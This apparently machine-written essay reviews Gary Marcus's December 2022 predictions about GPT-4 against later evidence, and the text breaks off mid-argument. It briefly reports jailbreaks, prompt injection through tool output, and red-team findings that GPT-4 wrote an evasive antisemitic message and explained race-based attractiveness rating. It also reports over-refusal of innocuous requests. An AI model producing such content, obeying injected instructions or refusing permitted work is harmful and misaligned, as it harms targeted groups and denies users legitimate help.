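# Gary Marcus's predictions about GPT-4 and how they held up

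## What Marcus predicted in December 2022

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. On 25 December 2022, about eleven weeks before the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published seven predictions about it in his online newsletter, under the title *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. He expected GPT-4 to be impressive but to still make things up, reason unreliably and fall short of general intelligence. He also had a theory of why, and recommended that AI researchers stop relying on ever larger language models if the predictions held. Even if the predictions came true, that would not necessarily support his theory.

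Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. His early research dealt with children's errors such as "goed" and "breaked". He argued against neural-network researchers who thought they could explain such errors without mental rules. In his first book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that an account of the mind has to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. When he made his predictions about GPT-4, he had been committed to a different way of building such systems for two decades.

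### Scaling and its critics

A large language model is a neural network, a program very loosely based on the connections in a brain, that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) described what it learns as a map of how likely words are to appear together in a given context. Because the model is trained to produce likely continuations, and a false sentence can be likely, it can make fluent statements that are false or made up, which researchers call hallucinations. In 2022, "large language model" usually meant a model that took in text and produced text, but the term has since widened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for models that process images, computer code and commands to other software.

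The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss of each, a number that is lower the better the model predicts text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. With N for the number of parameters and N_c for a constant, they found that

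L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

as long as data and computing power were not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, a gain of five percent. For computing power the exponent is 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much computation. These are small returns. What excited people was their regularity: the trends ran over more than six orders of magnitude without bending at the upper end, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten eventually. A few months later Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It could take on a new task from a few examples typed into the prompt, with no further training.

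Results like these led to the scaling hypothesis, the view that making such models bigger, with more data and computing power, is enough or nearly enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but it roughly means a system that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern argued that understanding might emerge from prediction alone. A network can memorize thousands of sums more easily than it can learn to add, but it cannot memorize every sum on the internet. With enough examples, the simplest way for it to predict the text well is to do the addition. If the same holds for other skills, larger models trained on more data will develop abilities that nobody designed.

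Marcus thought this was badly mistaken. He had explained why most fully in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Deep learning, the method behind all the models discussed here, is the training of neural networks with many layers. His main objection was that the scaling laws measure improvement at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehending them. He added that the laws are observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He also saw signs that they already mattered less than claimed, because researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had built models larger than GPT-3 and found that scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

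Marcus also had examples of easy questions that models got wrong, which he had been collecting since before GPT-3. In one, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." In 2022, Marcus argued over what such mistakes meant with the blogger Scott Alexander, who answered in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*.

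Instead of pure scaling, Marcus wanted neurosymbolic AI, meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. A symbolic rule can work on cases that don't resemble past ones. Given x = y + 2, a program can find x for any y, including values it has never processed. A neural network that learns from examples does well on cases that fall between them, but Marcus argued that it often fails on cases outside their range. In the *Nautilus* essay he pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. One contest in one game is weak evidence for a claim about intelligence in general, but it shows the kind of task he had in mind.

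OpenAI put ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its GPT models, online on 30 November 2022. More than a million people tried it within five days, by Kahn's account, and attention turned at once to GPT-4, the expected next model. One widely shared post in January 2023 put GPT-4 at 100 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "complete bullshit", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Altman complained that people more or less expected an AGI. He said in an interview that they were "begging to be disappointed and they will be", a remark Kahn (2023) quoted in a *Fortune* article on the release of GPT-4.

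### The seven predictions

Marcus began the post by praising GPT-4. "I guarantee that minds will be blown," he wrote. He knew several people who had tried it, and all were impressed. He said it would "totally eclipse" ChatGPT and would definitely seem smarter than its predecessors. He expected it to have more parameters and far more training text (by his figures, GPT-3 had used 750 gigabytes and GPT-2 had used 46), and he granted that bigger models had in many ways been better. The Decoder's news report at the time, *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*, took its headline from this part of the post.

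After the praise, Marcus predicted that there would be immense buzz, then careful scientific inspection, then a recognition that many problems remained. Altman shared much of this view. Within three weeks, he told an audience in San Francisco that the technology in general looks incredible in a first demonstration but shows its weaknesses after a hundred uses.

Marcus then set out what he called "seven dark predictions". In his order, they run as follows.

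1. GPT-4 will be "a bull in a china shop, reckless and hard to control". It will make a significant number of stupid errors. It will often do what the user wants and sometimes not, and people will find it hard to anticipate which.

2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will still be unreliable. It will solve many individual items from older benchmarks, the standard tests for such models, but trip up in longer and more complex scenarios. Asked about medicine, it will either resist answering or occasionally produce plausible and dangerous nonsense, and nobody will be able to trust it for reliable medical advice.

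3. Fluent hallucinations will still be common and easy to induce, and the risk that people use language models to create misinformation will grow. The guardrails, OpenAI's restrictions on what the model will answer, will be too weak in some places, where users get past them with "jailbreaks", and too strong in others, where the model rejects reasonable requests. Bad actors will eventually copy much of GPT-4 and leave the guardrails out.

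4. Developers will not be able to connect its output simply and directly to other software, such as a database or a virtual assistant, and get predictable results. GPT-4 will have no reliable models of the things it talks about that outside programs can use, and people who build assistants will not be able to map a user's words onto the user's intentions reliably enough.

5. GPT-4 "by itself" will not be an AGI. Without external aids it will not beat Cicero, a program from Meta, at the board game Diplomacy. It will not drive a car reliably. It will not guide a robot like Tesla's Optimus to anything near the versatility of Rosie the Robot, the housekeeper of science fiction. It will remain a "turbocharged pastiche generator", fine for brainstorming and first drafts.

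6. Alignment, the match between what humans want and what machines do, will still be a critical and unsolved problem. GPT-4 will not reliably follow a shared set of human values around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. People will discover examples of concealed bias "within days or months", and some of its advice will be "head-scratchingly bad".

7. Large language models may prove to be part of the route to AGI, but only part, and scaling alone will be useful "only to a point". Trustworthy general intelligence will come from more structured systems, with more built-in knowledge and at least some explicit tools for reasoning and planning. "Within a decade, maybe much less," the focus of AI will move from scaling language models to integrating them with many other techniques. Historians looking back from 2043 will see an early overemphasis on language models and a gradual swing back.

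Marcus's fifth prediction involves Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a game in which players bargain in private, form alliances, sometimes lie, and then reveal their moves at the same moment. Meta announced in November 2022 that Cicero had ranked in the top ten percent of people who played more than one game on an online site. Days later Marcus and Davis analyzed the program in an essay that *Communications of the ACM* also carried. Cicero used a language model to talk, but specialists had added separate modules that chose its strategy with methods from game theory and filtered out hallucinated messages before it sent them. They had trained it on 125,300 human games and a lot of hand-made data. Marcus and Davis credited Cicero's success to this structure rather than to sheer size. They also noted that it did only one thing, and guessed that a change in the rules would mean retraining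 it almost from scratch. Because GPT-4 is a generalist and experts built Cicero specifically for Diplomacy, a loss to Cicero would reveal little about GPT-4's general intelligence.

### Forecasts, explanation and advice

Predictions 1 to 6 are forecasts about one product, and anyone with access to GPT-4 could begin checking most of them on the day of release. Prediction 7 is a long-range forecast about a whole field. Surprisingly good results from GPT-4 would not disprove it, and a later, larger model could disprove it even if GPT-4 did badly.

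A causal explanation, which Marcus gave just before the list, underlies both. He had heard that GPT-4 had essentially the same architecture (the design of the network) as GPT-3, though he acknowledged that this was a rumor. If so, he reasoned, it would share a fundamental defect, "an inability to construct internal models of how the world works". A world model, as researchers call it, is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to reason. Without one, Marcus argued, GPT-4 could not understand things at an abstract level, and its errors would eventually reveal this. He thought fixing the defect would require "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models at their core.

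The forecasts could come true even if this explanation is wrong. A model might hallucinate because it has seen too little text on a subject, or because its makers trained it to produce likely sentences and did too little afterwards to correct false ones. Either cause would make predictions 1 to 3 come true, and either might be fixed without changing the architecture. Marcus did not argue against these alternatives in the post. His argument that the models lack world models is in the earlier essays and the collected flubs.

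At the end of the post, Marcus hoped that if all seven predictions proved correct, the field would "finally realize that it is time to move on". Taken literally, this condition is odd, because the seventh prediction allows a decade that runs to the end of 2032 and mentions historians writing in 2043. If it does come true, researchers will already have moved on. In practice, the advice has to rest on predictions 1 to 6. GPT-4's mistakes show that one round of scaling did not remove them, but they support moving on only when combined with the explanation that the fault lies in the design, so that further scaling would not remove them either.

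The wording of the predictions leaves room for judgment in scoring them. The subtitle, "7 predictions for 2023", gives the forecasts about GPT-4 a loose horizon, but only predictions 6 and 7 contain a date or deadline of their own. None of the seven has a probability attached, and the post's only outright guarantee is in its praise of GPT-4. The predictions also have no numerical thresholds, so readers must decide how many errors are "a significant number", how frequent "common" hallucinations are, and what it means to connect output "reliably" to other programs. GPT-4 could satisfy the first prediction whether it halved ChatGPT's error rate or didn't improve on it at all. The examples in prediction 5 are the firmest because a game of Diplomacy has a result, but a grader must still decide what counts as an external aid. The predictions were general enough that Marcus could later republish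 nearly all of them, with the next model's name substituted, as *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*.

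## The case that the predictions came true

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The same month, Marcus wrote that "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure" in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, a post that Communications of the ACM also carried. He praised its scores on standardized tests such as the LSAT (the American law-school entrance test), its ability to take in images, and its quick adoption in commercial products. In his view, it failed because it solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability that he had described a year earlier in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and people still could not rely on it to guide robots or scientific discovery.

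Marcus judged GPT-4 clearly better than its predecessors GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but "only quantitatively better". His case depends on this distinction. Suppose one model gets 30 out of 100 factual questions wrong and its successor gets 15 wrong. The successor is much better, but if its errors are of the same sort and a user still can't tell which answers are wrong, the user has to check all 100 either way. Marcus had predicted that GPT-4 would lack reliability, and a lower error rate doesn't settle whether people can rely on a model.

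One of his examples was web search. GPT-4 had little information about events after September 2021, when most of its training text ended, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Microsoft's search engine Bing gave GPT-4 current search results, yet Marcus wrote that hallucination in Bing "remains rampant". He supported this with a single example from the previous week, which shows that the errors happened but not how often.

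He also objected to OpenAI's secrecy. The company withheld GPT-4's size, training data, computing power and architectural details, citing competition and safety. Marcus called this a step backwards for science, because outsiders could not explain the model's successes or predict its failures. It also made his own theory hard to check, since he had relied on a rumor about GPT-4's architecture. OpenAI confirmed only that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the same general type of network as GPT-3, and that it was trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers steer the model.

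### Grading predictions 1 to 6

Much of the best evidence for Marcus comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present its product well. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that the model had similar limitations to earlier GPT models and was "not fully reliable", because it hallucinated facts and made reasoning errors. Marcus thought the report's section on limitations read in some ways like a repeat of his 2022 essay. The report also included a system card, a document about the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran before release.

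The grades below take each prediction in its ordinary sense.

| Prediction | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hard to control, with stupid errors that are hard to predict | OpenAI acknowledged simple reasoning errors out of keeping with the model's general ability | True |
| 2. Unreliable reasoning, especially in complex scenarios; untrustworthy medical advice | High exam scores, including in medicine, but only 3 of 45 hard programming problems solved | Mostly true |
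| 3. Common hallucinations; guardrails both too weak and too strong; a growing risk of misinformation | Fewer factual errors than GPT-3.5, but many left; jailbreaks and needless refusals; less harm from misinformation than Marcus feared | Mostly true |
| 4. Output that developers cannot reliably connect to other software | The June 2023 version matched complex formats less than 40% of the time; OpenAI guaranteed the format from August 2024 | True at release, only partly true later |
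| 5. Not an AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft both described it as falling short of one | True, with the Diplomacy claim ungraded |
| 6. Alignment unsolved, with bias and some very bad advice | Biased and hateful output from the version OpenAI launched | True |

Prediction 1 is the easiest to confirm. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 sometimes made simple reasoning errors that "do not seem to comport with competence across so many domains". It could also accept obviously false statements from a user and be confidently wrong without checking its work. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users and showed people the answers of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without telling them which was which. People preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 percent of the prompts, a clear win, but did not prefer it on the remaining prompts, roughly three in ten.

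The prediction also held that errors would be hard to anticipate, and here OpenAI's results might seem to count against Marcus. The company had forecast GPT-4's text-prediction loss before training finished. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to much smaller models, where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are constants, and c is a floor below which the loss cannot fall. The forecast was very accurate, although the smaller models had used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But this is a forecast of an average. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would pass a set of programming problems, which it had sorted into six groups by difficulty. Those forecasts mostly did well too, yet GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group, and OpenAI noted that larger models sometimes do worse on an individual problem. A user needs to know whether the next answer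 is right, and the curve is no help with that.

Prediction 2, that GPT-4 would solve many items from older benchmarks, came true. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. On grade-school mathematics problems it scored 92.0 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice problems in the training data. GPT-4 also solved 15 problems from Marcus that GPT-3 had failed, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. Its most famous result was on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, where it scored around the top ten percent of test takers and GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom ten percent.

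He had also said that GPT-4 would trip up in longer and more complex scenarios. The clearest sign of this in OpenAI's results is its performance on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones, so its success rate fell from 76 percent to 7 percent as the problems got harder. People also do worse on hard problems, so this alone doesn't show a defect peculiar to language models. On the AMC 12, an American mathematics contest for older school students, GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150, twice GPT-3.5's score. On the AMC 10, for younger students, it scored 30, lower than GPT-3.5's 36. These results are stranger, because a person who doubled their score on the harder contest would not normally get worse at the easier one.

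The part of prediction 2 about medicine is more doubtful. GPT-4 scored 75 percent on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a set of practice questions for doctors, against 53 percent for GPT-3.5. An independent study, *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024), showed that it also did well in Polish on the tests doctors take to qualify as specialists. These results are impressive for a program that, on Marcus's account, doesn't understand medicine.

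But Marcus had predicted something narrower, that GPT-4 would "occasionally" produce dangerous nonsense and would not be trustworthy enough to give reliable medical advice. A candidate can pass an exam with many wrong answers. Exam questions also supply the facts needed to answer them, whereas a patient may leave out an important one. OpenAI didn't allow customers to use its models to offer health advice. The ban may have had as much to do with legal liability as with accuracy, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that GPT-4 was ready to give such advice. "Mostly true" seems fair, though Marcus's wording would have let him claim success even if the nonsense was very rare.

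Marcus's prediction also covered psychological reasoning, including theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. OpenAI's tables of exams and benchmarks include no test of this. The closest is a school psychology exam, on which GPT-4 got the top mark, but that tests knowledge of psychology as a subject. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show whether he was right about this part.

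For prediction 3, OpenAI measured two kinds of hallucination. In open-domain hallucination, a model confidently states something false about the world. In closed-domain hallucination, a model told to use only a given text, such as an article it is summarizing, adds things that aren't in it. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. The questions behind the 19-point figure were deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would see a false statement. Whether hallucinations were still "common" depends on how the model is used.

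*Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-4's judgments of whether models' answers contained hallucinations with human judgments. For five of the models, including GPT-4 itself, the two agreed 91 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers traced some of the disagreements to hallucinations by GPT-4, as Marcus would expect, for instance when it could not determine whether a context was consistent. They still considered GPT-4 an acceptable and cheaper substitute for expert judges.

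His strongest evidence on truthfulness comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs questions with false but tempting answers. One question asks for the full name of an American guitarist, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the right answer is Perkins. Before RLHF, GPT-4 was "only slightly better" than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, and the large improvement came afterwards. This fits Marcus's 2022 argument that scaling was faltering on truthfulness in particular. It fits his remedy less well, since OpenAI got the improvement from more training and not from a new architecture.

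The guardrails were too weak in some places and too strong in others, as Marcus had predicted. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but that jailbreaks still worked. It also warned that RLHF could make a model overly cautious and refuse innocuous requests. An early version of GPT-4 had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI corrected this before launch, which shows that it could reduce such errors one kind at a time, though it didn't claim to have removed them.

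Marcus was less accurate about misinformation. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, a New Year post that also reviewed his earlier forecasts, he wrote that AI-generated misinformation had become increasingly widespread but that its effects had so far "been less than I feared". Prediction 3 was about a growing risk, not damage, so the concession doesn't make it false, but that risk was his stated reason for worrying about hallucinations. He had also predicted that bad actors would copy much of GPT-4 and leave out its guardrails. By the end of 2024 he could point to many models at about GPT-4's level, but that doesn't show that bad actors built any of them.

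### Connecting GPT-4 to other software

Prediction 4 held up well in March 2023 but became harder to defend in June, when OpenAI introduced function calling (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). A developer gives GPT-4 a list of functions, which are small programs it can request, and describes the inputs each one needs. When a user types a question such as "How many orders did Acme, Inc. place last month?", the model returns a database query in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The developer's software runs the query and passes the result back to the model. This is very close to what Marcus had said people would not be able to do reliably, since his examples were databases and virtual assistants.

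The software developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, recalled that the model usually returned what he had asked for, but that there was always a chance of output in the wrong format. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored less than 40 percent on the company's test of complicated formats. A newer model, GPT-4o, reached 93 percent after OpenAI trained it specifically to follow such formats. OpenAI judged that this was still not reliable enough for developers, so it added a second method, which raised the score to 100 percent.

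The second method is called constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally it can choose any token. OpenAI's software turns the developer's format into a grammar, which is a set of rules. After each token, the software works out which tokens the rules allow next and sets the probability of all the others to practically zero. The model then cannot break the format unless it refuses a request or runs out of space.

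This only partly answers Marcus's complaint. He meant that developers would not be able to map a user's words onto the user's intentions reliably enough, and a valid format doesn't make that more reliable. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks for all orders from May of last year that were fulfilled "but not delivered on time". The format ensures that the model's query uses real column names and valid comparison signs, but not that the model picks the right sign. A query for orders delivered before the expected date would pass every check and return the orders that arrived early. OpenAI acknowledged that a model could still make mistakes in the values it fills in.

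OpenAI also warned of a new problem in 2023. Text returned by an outside tool, such as the contents of a web page, could contain instructions that the model would carry out. OpenAI advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask users to confirm before the software sent an email or bought something.

Marcus could also cite constrained decoding as support for his view. Training took the model to 93 percent, and a symbolic grammar outside the neural network did the rest, which is the kind of combination he had been recommending. The point holds for file formats, but it would be a stretch to treat it as evidence about intelligence, because the grammar only checks the form of the output and doesn't reason about its content. He had also predicted that developers wouldn't be able to connect GPT-4 "simply and directly", but by late 2024 much of the connecting had become simple. He could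 still point to virtual assistants, writing in the New Year post that language models had not markedly improved commercial ones such as Amazon's Alexa by the end of 2024.

### General intelligence and alignment

OpenAI described GPT-4 as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. GPT-4 also couldn't learn from experience and could take in only a limited amount of text at once. By most definitions of artificial general intelligence, that makes prediction 5 correct. Marcus's specific examples are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-4 produced text, so it could not have driven a car or run a robot unless someone built the rest of the system, and Marcus had ruled out external aids at least for Diplomacy. A Diplomacy match against Cicero would have been a proper test, but Marcus cited none when he later scored his predictions.

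The main challenge came from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, called GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, citing abilities such as reasoning, creativity and deduction. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He asked whether a calculator or Apple's assistant Siri might also count as an early and incomplete AGI, and added that the researchers acknowledged GPT-4 could not yet plan complex tasks.

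The comparison with a calculator is unfair, because the Microsoft researchers were struck that one program could do so many different things. But Marcus is right that an incomplete AGI is not yet an AGI, so prediction 5 came true even if the researchers' claim was correct.

His better objection was that outsiders have to test GPT-4 on new problems to know whether it can reason, and they couldn't tell which problems were new without access to the training data. Marcus also reported, citing Ernest Davis, that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data, which would spoil new tests as people invented them. OpenAI did look for exam questions that were in GPT-4's training data, scored each exam with and without them, and published the lower score. It also found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally got into the training data, so it left that benchmark out.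 Outsiders could not repeat these checks, though. The exam scores are probably about right, but they are weak evidence on whether GPT-4 was more than the "turbocharged pastiche generator" Marcus had predicted.

Marcus predicted that people would find examples of bias within "days or months" (prediction 6), and OpenAI published some with the release. It had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for flaws, and it concluded that both the early version and the launch version continued to reinforce social biases. Some versions gave evasive answers when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. When a tester asked for a program that would rate people's attractiveness by gender and race, both the early version and the launch version explained how to write one, though they also noted that attractiveness is subjective. When asked for an antisemitic message that Twitter would not remove,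 the launch version wrote one in politer words.

OpenAI agreed that alignment remained unsolved, as Marcus had predicted, though the company had made real progress on safety. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5.

### How Marcus scored himself

In the New Year post, Marcus wrote that his seven predictions about GPT-4 had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with number seven still pending. This is a broader claim than the original, which was only about GPT-4. He didn't go through the predictions one by one, so readers can't tell which ones he meant to qualify with "largely". Elsewhere in the post he admitted errors, such as being "flat out wrong" about investors' appetite for OpenAI.

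In late July 2025, he republished the list for GPT-5 with a few lines trimmed, and said of the original, "I was right on the money then." When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that he stood by his predictions "from a couple weeks ago".

The edits are small but not all trivial. In prediction 4 he added agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to the virtual assistants he had mentioned before. He cut the sentence about bad actors copying the model and both sentences about medicine, where the exam results had made his case look weakest. He gave no reason for these cuts beyond trimming. Without the medical sentences, though, prediction 2 is harder to refute than in 2022, because he no longer names a profession whose standards GPT-5 might meet.

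Two days after GPT-5's release, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that the model "still fails in all the same qualitative ways as its predecessors", the same verdict he had given GPT-4. He did not specify in either case how reliable a model would have to become before he would call it qualitatively better. The prediction he admitted getting most wrong was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable.

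## The case that the predictions prove little

Marcus's critics mostly accept that GPT-4 made things up and reasoned unreliably, but they deny that this supports his theory. They argue that a model's mistakes on easy questions are poor evidence of a permanent defect, because the next model usually gets the same questions right. They also argue that his predictions were so safe that they would have come true even if his theory were wrong.

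### Mistakes that the next model fixed

Scott Alexander made the first argument in *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks require true intelligence. Then a bigger model of the same kind does the tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

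Alexander tested this on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, from a list Marcus published in January 2020. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 had given the total as five. Alexander gave the same prompts to the newest version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including the one about grape juice, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of six.

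Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the questions. GPT-3 had completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus wanted "English". But Americans rarely announce that they speak English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess for the next word. When he reworded the prompt to ask for a Trenton native's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He agreed that the models had improved, but he saw his examples as samples of general problems, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, which he didn't think any model had solved. Ernest Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts the old model got wrong, so he couldn't detect new errors on prompts it had got right. Davis compared the two versions on the full set of questions and found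 a smaller improvement, with some answers getting worse. The full set, listed in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), has 157 tests, many more than Alexander's sample.

Davis's point is serious because GPT-3 usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any given question correctly. If someone collects the questions it got wrong and asks them again, it will get about half of them right without having improved.

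In March 2023 a reader of Alexander's post gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts, after telling it to complete each one in 50 words or less, mainly to save time. By the reader's own grading, GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly, which luck can't explain. But nine of the prompts were originally failures of GPT-2, though people often describe all 15 as failures of GPT-3. By Alexander's count, the newer GPT-3 had already earned between 9.5 and 11.5 points out of 15, so GPT-4 gained only about four or five points.

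Skeptics objected that GPT-4 had probably been trained on the questions, since they were famous and online. The reader rephrased a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another commenter pointed out that web pages quoting the prompts usually included GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied those pages would have repeated the mistakes. OpenAI could still have added correct answers on purpose, and a couple of rephrased questions is a tiny sample, but memorization probably doesn't explain the whole result.

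By then Marcus had new examples. He wrote that GPT-4 "cannot understand the word 'third'", because it made mistakes when asked for the third word or letter of a sentence. Its defenders pointed out that GPT-4 receives text as tokens, so it has no direct access to the letters inside a word. On this account, the mistakes have more to do with the form of its input than with its reasoning.

That works better for letters than for words. One user asked GPT-4 for the third letter of the third word of the question, which began "What is the". The answer is "e", but GPT-4 took "third" to be the third word and gave its third letter, "i". It got the spelling right but miscounted the words, even though spaces separate them. However, another user reported that GPT-4 could find the third digit of the third three-digit prime number, which is hard to do without some grasp of "third". GPT-4 did make these mistakes,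 but Marcus's explanation of them was too strong.

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had worked with Marcus on his dissertation, defended finding new examples. He called them scientific probes of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, and he saw no reason for critics to commit to one fixed test. This is fair, since nobody has a list of tasks that would establish general intelligence. But Pinker also doubted that each new GPT would avoid the mistakes of the last, and on these 15 prompts GPT-4 did avoid them. If some class of problems is hard for language models in principle, someone should be able to write a benchmark that each new generation fails.

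In February 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that the cycle was still going. Marcus had just asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their population, area and income, found that it left some out, and called the excitement about AGI "the madness of crowds". Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd gave the same requests to o1, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and found none of the errors Marcus had reported. Todd granted that the table probably still contained some mistakes and that scaling would eventually run out.

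In a post marking his birthday that month, Marcus conceded that his 2022 essay hadn't anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. He maintained that the essay was "bang on" in most other respects.

### Alexander's bet with Vitor

The fairest test of Alexander's argument involved image generation. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a scene. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor thought this showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building general AI. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve most of it.

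They bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, an image model got at least three of the five scenes right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory after three months, using images from Google's Imagen, and his readers objected. Professional graders at Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, gave Imagen one out of five and, in January 2024, gave DALL-E 3 two. Alexander later reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five right, each on the first try, and that Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed his win.

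The next day Marcus responded in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered the underlying skill of building a scene from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander's own post included a harder picture that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right.

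Both men have a point, but the bet weakened the theory more than Marcus admitted. Vitor had attributed a particular failure to a missing world model, and three years later models no longer failed that way on the agreed prompts. Anyone who still holds the theory has to say which failures will last. Marcus does so only loosely in his forecast for 2027, because a model that can't draw a three-headed bear may still be vastly better than DALL-E 2.

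In the comments on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" wouldn't solve hallucinations and reasoning. That claim is narrower and easier to defend, because a model's success doesn't count against it if the developers also improved the model in other ways.

### Predictions that were too safe

Marcus himself provided the best evidence that his GPT-4 predictions were safe. In his June 2022 reply to Alexander, he offered to bet that he and Davis, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, could find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he agreed that they could. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus called the offer a "sucker bet" and said that Alexander had been wise to refuse it. Six months later, he included much the same expectation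 in his list as predictions 1 and 2.

Alexander expected failures because he thought GPT models were still small. He suggested that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, by his rounding a thousand times as many as GPT-3, but called the figure irresponsible because nobody knows how to compare the two. If reasoning well takes something near that size, GPT-3 should reason a little, but badly. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and she got 73 percent right to GPT-3's 63 percent. One child is a tiny sample, but nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she could never learn to reason.

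Marcus complained that Alexander had accused him of claiming proof, when he had claimed only evidence. Alexander changed the wording. But the objection applies to evidence too. An observation favors one theory over another only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if skepticism is right) / P(observation if the scaling hypothesis is right)

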